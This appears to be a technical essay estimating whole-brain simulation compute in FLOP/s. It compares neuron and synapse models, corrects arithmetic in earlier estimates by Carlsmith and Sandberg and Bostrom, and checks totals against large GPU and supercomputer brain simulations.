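The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each FLOP per simulated millisecond in a neuron model adds 8.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to a whole-brain total. An LIF neuron takes 5 FLOPs per millisecond, which gives a neuron term of 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A cell with 1,000 HH compartments takes 5.1 million FLOPs per millisecond, excluding its synapses, which gives 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The effect of this millionfold difference on the total depends on the size of the synapse term.

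### The synapse term

Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse and by 1 to 100 FLOPs for each arriving spike. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith's rates are much lower because he relies mainly on the brain's energy supply. He cites Lennie (2003), who calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex and found that 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus give higher averages, often 0.5 to 4 spikes per second (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). But electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, so these averages are probably too high for the brain as a whole. At 4 spikes per second, the upper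 end of the synapse term would be 4 × 10¹⁷.

The upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike covers the 40 FLOPs that Sarpeshkar allowed in 2010 for the gradual rise and fall of a synapse's conductance, plus a margin for anything else that a single addition leaves out.

### When the neuron term matters

The table gives the neuron term for 86 billion identical cells, using the compute per neuron from the earlier sections. The last three columns give the neurons' share of the total for three sizes of synapse term.

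| Neuron model | FLOPs per neuron per ms | Neuron term (FLOP/s) | Share at 10¹³ | Share at 10¹⁵ | Share at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF, 1 ms steps | 5 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 98% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 13 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 99% | 53% | 1% |
| LIF, 0.1 ms steps | 50 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | over 99% | 81% | 4% |
| LIF with a moving threshold, 0.1 ms steps | 110 | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ | over 99% | 90% | 9% |
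| Izhikevich, RK4, 0.1 ms steps | 650 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | over 99% | 98% | 36% |
| HH, usual figure | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | over 99% | 99% | 51% |
| HH, forward Euler, 0.01 ms steps | 11,800 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | over 99% | over 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 HH compartments, without synapses | 5.1 million | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Smallest surrogate, arriving spikes only | 2,700 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | – | – | – |
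| ELM surrogate, all inputs | 110,000 | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | – | – | – |
| Convolutional surrogate, all inputs | 18.3 million | 1.6 × 10²¹ | – | – | – |

The surrogates have no shares because their counts already include the handling of input spikes.

The same comparison works for a single neuron. The two terms are equal when

FLOPs per neuron per ms = synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike / 1,000

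With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and Carlsmith's other ranges, the right-hand side lies between 0.1 and 1,000. A neuron model that takes more than 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond accounts for at least half the total across these ranges. The LIF model falls well inside the range, so its share can be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything. An estimator using LIF neurons should focus on firing rates and synapse counts, whereas the time step and solver usually matter more for HH neurons.

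### Carlsmith's budget for firing decisions

Carlsmith calls the neuron term the budget for "firing decisions", the conversion of synaptic input into output spikes. He lists five possible levels for 100 billion neurons:

- A single artificial unit that replaces negative sums with zero, computed every 10 ms, gives 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- The Izhikevich model gives about 10¹⁵.
- The HH model gives about 10¹⁷.
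- The convolutional surrogate gives about 10²¹.
- A detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell gives 10²⁴, which he marks with a question mark.

He takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the plausible range and the Izhikevich figure as a decent default. He thinks the brain's tasks don't require an HH model of every neuron. Simpler models have predicted spikes fairly well, and the convolutional surrogate was the only substantial evidence he found that dendrites raise the estimate dramatically. He also had the impression that many computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would agree. This last reason is weak because, as he says himself, his interviewees probably leaned towards low estimates. The later, smaller surrogates strengthen his case against the 10²¹ figure, although even the smallest gives 2.3 × 10¹⁷, slightly above his upper limit.

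The range also depends heavily on the time step. The HH figure is 12,000 times the figure for the artificial unit. A factor of 120 comes from the operations per step, and a factor of 100 from using steps of 0.1 ms instead of 10 ms.

Carlsmith mentions evidence that could move the neuron term in either direction. In some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons, standard solvers need steps as short as 0.001 ms to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. At that step, an LIF neuron takes 5,000 FLOPs per millisecond and the brain total is 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the usual HH figure. Paul Christiano suggested to him that a program could reduce the estimate by collecting a neuron's input over many time steps and then computing the output spikes for the whole period at once.

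The figure of 10²⁴ for the detailed cell is almost certainly far too high. Carlsmith got it by multiplying the surrogate's FLOPs by roughly 1,000, because the surrogate reportedly ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model. But much of that speed probably came from hardware that suits the surrogate's arithmetic. A hand count gives 5.7 million FLOPs per millisecond for a pyramidal cell with 642 compartments, HH channels and simple synapses, and about 26 million for one with nine channel types throughout and NMDA receptors at most synapses. For 86 billion cells, that comes to between 5 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about the same as the total for the convolutional surrogate.

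Carlsmith's overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s covers synapses, firing decisions and learning together. The upper ends of the synapse and neuron terms add up to 2 × 10¹⁷, but he works in orders of magnitude and ignores the factor of two. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

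### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computation needed to copy a particular brain into a computer at different levels of detail. Two of these levels correspond to the neuron models discussed here. The roadmap gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking neural network and 10²² FLOP/s for "electrophysiology", which uses Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations in every compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom describe these as debatable order-of-magnitude figures. Other writers still cite them, although neither figure follows from its stated inputs.

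For the spiking network, the inputs are 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOPs per item and 1,000 time steps per second. Carlsmith points out that these do not give the published figure of 10¹⁸. The product is 10¹⁹ if the items are connections, and 10¹⁵, close to the Izhikevich row in the table, if they are neurons. The published figure matches one operation per connection per millisecond. It therefore measures the computation needed to update synapses at every time step, and the neurons would account for only about a thousandth of it.

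For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ compartments, or 10,000 per neuron. Each compartment takes 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, so the total should be 10²¹ FLOP/s. Their figure is 10²² because they multiply the 1,000 FLOPs by 10,000 steps per second, which counts a full millisecond's computation for every 0.1 ms step.

An appendix to the roadmap calculates the same case again. It gives each of the 10¹⁵ compartments "1200 FLOPS", citing Izhikevich, and arrives at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's 1,200 operations cover one millisecond rather than one second, so the correct total is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With both mistakes corrected, the roadmap's two figures for electrophysiology agree at about 10²¹, instead of differing by a factor of 8,000. The corrected figure also fits the table above. The roadmap has ten times as many compartments per neuron as the 1,000-compartment cell but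 takes a quarter as many steps, so its total is about 2.5 times as large.

The same row of the appendix contains an even larger error in storage. At 14 bytes each, 10¹⁵ compartments need 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, but the appendix gives 1.12 × 10²⁸. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the incorrect number in 2025 as the upper end of the roadmap's storage range.

### The two scenarios of the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements for simulating the brains of several species, including humans, with two sets of models. The simpler set has LIF neurons and alpha-function synapses, whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other set has five-compartment HH neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, which briefly weaken or strengthen depending on how often they have been active. Neither set includes long-term learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories.

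They conclude that emulating a human brain with clock-driven updates would take a very large cluster, but no larger than one such as Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 100,000 GPUs. Colossus has a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

Synapses account for most of the computation in such an emulation. Updating an alpha-function synapse takes about four operations per step, so updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every 0.1 ms takes 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The LIF neurons take 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at most about a thousandth of the total.

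If the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, the neuron term becomes the larger one instead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the compute by several orders of magnitude, even in the scenario with HH neurons, which still need an update at every step. By the usual HH count, a neuron with five compartments takes 6,000 FLOPs per millisecond, so the neuron term for the whole brain is 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is at least 84 per cent of the total when added to Carlsmith's synapse term.

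Experts disagree about whether synapses or firing decisions dominate the total because the answer depends on how often the program updates each synapse. One neuroscientist told Carlsmith that the computation for firing decisions would be negligible, because the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. That is true if the program updates both at every step. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, each synapse is updated about once per second and each neuron at least 1,000 times per second, which offsets the larger number of synapses.

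Modeling dendrites can further increase the neuron model's share of the total. Carlsmith's argument that a tree of dendritic branches adds little computation assumes a baseline model that uses one FLOP for every input at every time step. If the baseline counts only arriving spikes, the branches can account for most of the computation. A hundred branches per neuron, each using 11 FLOPs per update and updated every millisecond, would add 9.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, almost as much as Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

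### Estimates that assume no neuron model

Several well-known estimates of brain compute would be the same whether every neuron were an LIF neuron or a cell with thousands of compartments. Carlsmith's literature survey includes four kinds of such estimates.

Some estimates count only events at synapses. In 2017, Max Tegmark multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections per neuron and one spike per second to get 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This counts one FLOP for each spike at each synapse and none for the neuron model.

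Others start from a function that engineers can already reproduce. Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the brain. Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep learning systems for tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is sufficient.

The research group AI Impacts estimated how much communication takes place between neurons and converted it to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in existing computers. The result was about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

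The highest figure comes from a physical limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that, given this minimum, a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second.

If one of these figures matches a row of the table, that is not evidence for the row's neuron model. Drexler's figure is close to the Izhikevich total, but he did not consider what a neuron does. At most, such estimates suggest that the brain's tasks can be performed with much less compute than the totals for detailed cells.

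A brain compute estimate should be quoted with its purpose. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for reproducing the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular person's brain. The second figure allows 1,000 calculations for every spike at a synapse, to cover interactions in the dendrites. Someone who quotes only the 10¹⁹ as "the brain's computing power" treats the computation needed for one way of copying a brain as a requirement for matching what it does. The roadmap's figures can be misread in the same way, because Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating the requirements for emulation.

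### Counting synaptic input twice

An LIF neuron with fading conductances takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond instead of 5, and each arriving spike then needs only one addition. With 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second, the whole-brain total is 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the neurons plus 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the synapses.

An estimate that uses the same 13-FLOP neuron and also includes Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs per spike counts the fading twice. This raises the total from 2.1 × 10¹⁵ to 4.1 × 10¹⁶, which is about 20 times too high.

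Counting synapses twice causes a proportionally smaller error for detailed cells. Updating 10,000 simple synapses at every step adds 2.4 million FLOPs per millisecond to the 1,000-compartment cell and raises its whole-brain total from 4.4 × 10²⁰ to 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Adding Carlsmith's synapse term to this total would count the synapses again, but even the term's upper end of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would not change the first three digits.

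Sarpeshkar's lower bound of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s appears to undercount neuron computation by including only one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley model each time a neuron spikes. Running the model continuously for 86 billion neurons would add 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and more than double his total.

### Numbers of different precision

FLOP totals also mix operations on numbers of different bit lengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough to add a synaptic weight, since studies suggest that a synapse stores at least about five bits and that a membrane potential has a resolution of six or seven bits. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16 bits.

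Eight bits may be enough for the synapse term but not for solving a neuron's equations. Eight bits give 256 values, which are about 0.5 mV apart over a range of 130 mV. If an LIF neuron has a time constant of 10 ms and its voltage is 10 mV above rest, the voltage should fall by 0.1 mV in a step of 0.1 ms. Rounding to the nearest value turns this change into zero, so the voltage never decays. The operations in the neuron term therefore need more bits, and a computer's rated speed at 8 or 16 bits may overstate how fast it could perform them.

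### Weighting by cell type

The table gives every neuron the same model, which is most misleading when that model is detailed. Of the brain's 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and fewer than one billion elsewhere, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and typically have about four short dendrites, so it makes no sense to model them with the 1,000 compartments used for a pyramidal cell.

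The next table uses an HH point neuron for the cerebellum and keeps the 1,000-compartment cell for the rest.

| Region | Neurons | Model | FLOPs per neuron per ms | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 1,000 HH compartments | 5.1 million | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | HH point neuron | 1,200 | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Other regions | 1 billion | 1,000 HH compartments | 5.1 million | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ |
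| **Total** | **86 billion** | | | **8.7 × 10¹⁹** |

The total falls by a factor of five, from 4.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.7 × 10¹⁹, and four fifths of the neurons now account for a thousandth of the computation.

The cerebellum also contains Purkinje cells, which have some of the largest dendritic trees in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation from 2000 with 244,000 granule cells and 16 Purkinje cells of 4,500 compartments each. At that ratio, the human cerebellum would have 4.5 million Purkinje cells. Simulating them with HH channels in every compartment would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, slightly more than simulating all the granule cells. Even ten times as many Purkinje cells would add only about one per cent to the total.

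The cortical figure is probably still too high, because most cortical neurons are smaller than the large pyramidal cells that modellers tend to reconstruct. With 300 compartments per cell, as assumed earlier for the mouse cortex, the total drops to 2.6 × 10¹⁹, a seventeenth of the unweighted figure.

Weighting matters much less for point neurons. If every neuron is modelled as an Izhikevich neuron, the cerebellum accounts for 80 per cent of the neuron term, and replacing its granule cells with LIF neurons only halves the total.

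The synapse term needs the same correction. The human neocortex has about 164 trillion synapses, or 10,000 per neuron. Applying that average to all 86 billion neurons in the brain gives 860 trillion. But a model of the human cerebellum by Yamazaki and colleagues, built from anatomical measurements, has 5.4 trillion synapses for 68 billion neurons, or about 80 each. By these figures, the neocortex and cerebellum together have about 170 trillion synapses, near the lower end of Carlsmith's range. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike at each synapse, the synapse term is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Even the LIF neuron term is more than twice as large.

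### Checking the totals against large simulations

Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Their model used LIF neurons with four types of synaptic receptor, each with its own conductance. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time, at average firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second.

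By hand count, such a neuron takes about 21 operations per step, with 5 for the LIF equation and 4 for each receptor type. This count leaves out any voltage dependence of the NMDA receptors. At 7 spikes per second, with one operation per arriving spike, simulating the brain would take 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per simulated second with 1 ms steps, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶ with 0.1 ms steps.

Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, write that the simulation used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), presumably referring to the GPUs' peak speed. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, so at that peak the GPUs could have performed 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second, which is 350 to 3,000 times the hand count.

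Yamazaki and colleagues' cerebellum simulation has a similar gap. It used the same general type of neuron and ran 578 times slower than real time on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that peak, the machine could have performed about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second, whereas simulating the neurons takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ with 1 ms steps or ten times that with 0.1 ms steps.

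These runs are consistent with the point-neuron rows but only set a loose upper limit on them. A simulation on a much smaller computer sets a tighter one. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated one second of a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors running at 3 GHz, which took 50 days, or 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles. A processor can perform several operations in one cycle or none, so cycles are not equivalent to FLOPs. Still, the number of cycles is about a twentieth of the number of operations the Fudan GPUs could have performed, even though Izhikevich's network had 20 times as many synapses and its connections had to be regenerated at every step. If every cell used his own model, the neuron equations took 1.3 to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than one per cent of the number of cycles.

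Communication probably explains the difference, since each of 14,012 GPUs has many more partners to exchange spikes with than each of 27 processors. Wang and Aimone describe how the Fudan team reduced this traffic by routing messages between groups of GPUs through designated nodes, and overlapped computation with communication.

The Fudan running times also give a rough idea of how much of the running time depends on spikes. If the shortest time belongs to the lowest firing rate, the longest to the highest, and the time rises linearly between them, then the simulation would run 49 times slower than real time with no spikes, and each additional spike per second would add 2.3 to that factor. At 7 spikes per second, the fixed part would account for three quarters of the running time. It includes the exchange of messages at every step as well as the neuron updates, so it does not measure the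 neuron term alone.

Wang and Aimone note that the network had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, and infer that today's largest machines are close to what is needed to model every synapse, though slower than real time. Running that model in real time at the same efficiency would take a computer at least 65 times faster, with a peak speed of about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They expect that adding dendrites and learning could eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, account for most of the computation, although they call this speculation.

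A simulation's slowdown relative to real time is easy to forget when converting the run into FLOP/s per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom report 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron for a network of 22 million six-compartment HH neurons, which ran on a computer with 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. This is less than half of what a single HH compartment needs in real time. The simulation took 5,942 seconds for each simulated second, so the computer could perform up to 3.1 billion operations per neuron per simulated second.

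A successful run also doesn't show that the neuron model is good enough. Lu and colleagues tuned their network to brain scans and reached a correlation of 0.75 with the measured activity across the cortex. Each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons for several seconds. Many different neuron models could therefore produce the same match.

Memory limited the Fudan simulation as well. With 16 gigabytes per GPU, the machine had 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. At the same bytes per synapse, a network with 10¹⁵ synapses would need about 20 times as many of these GPUs to store its connections, even if simulating its neurons took no computation.
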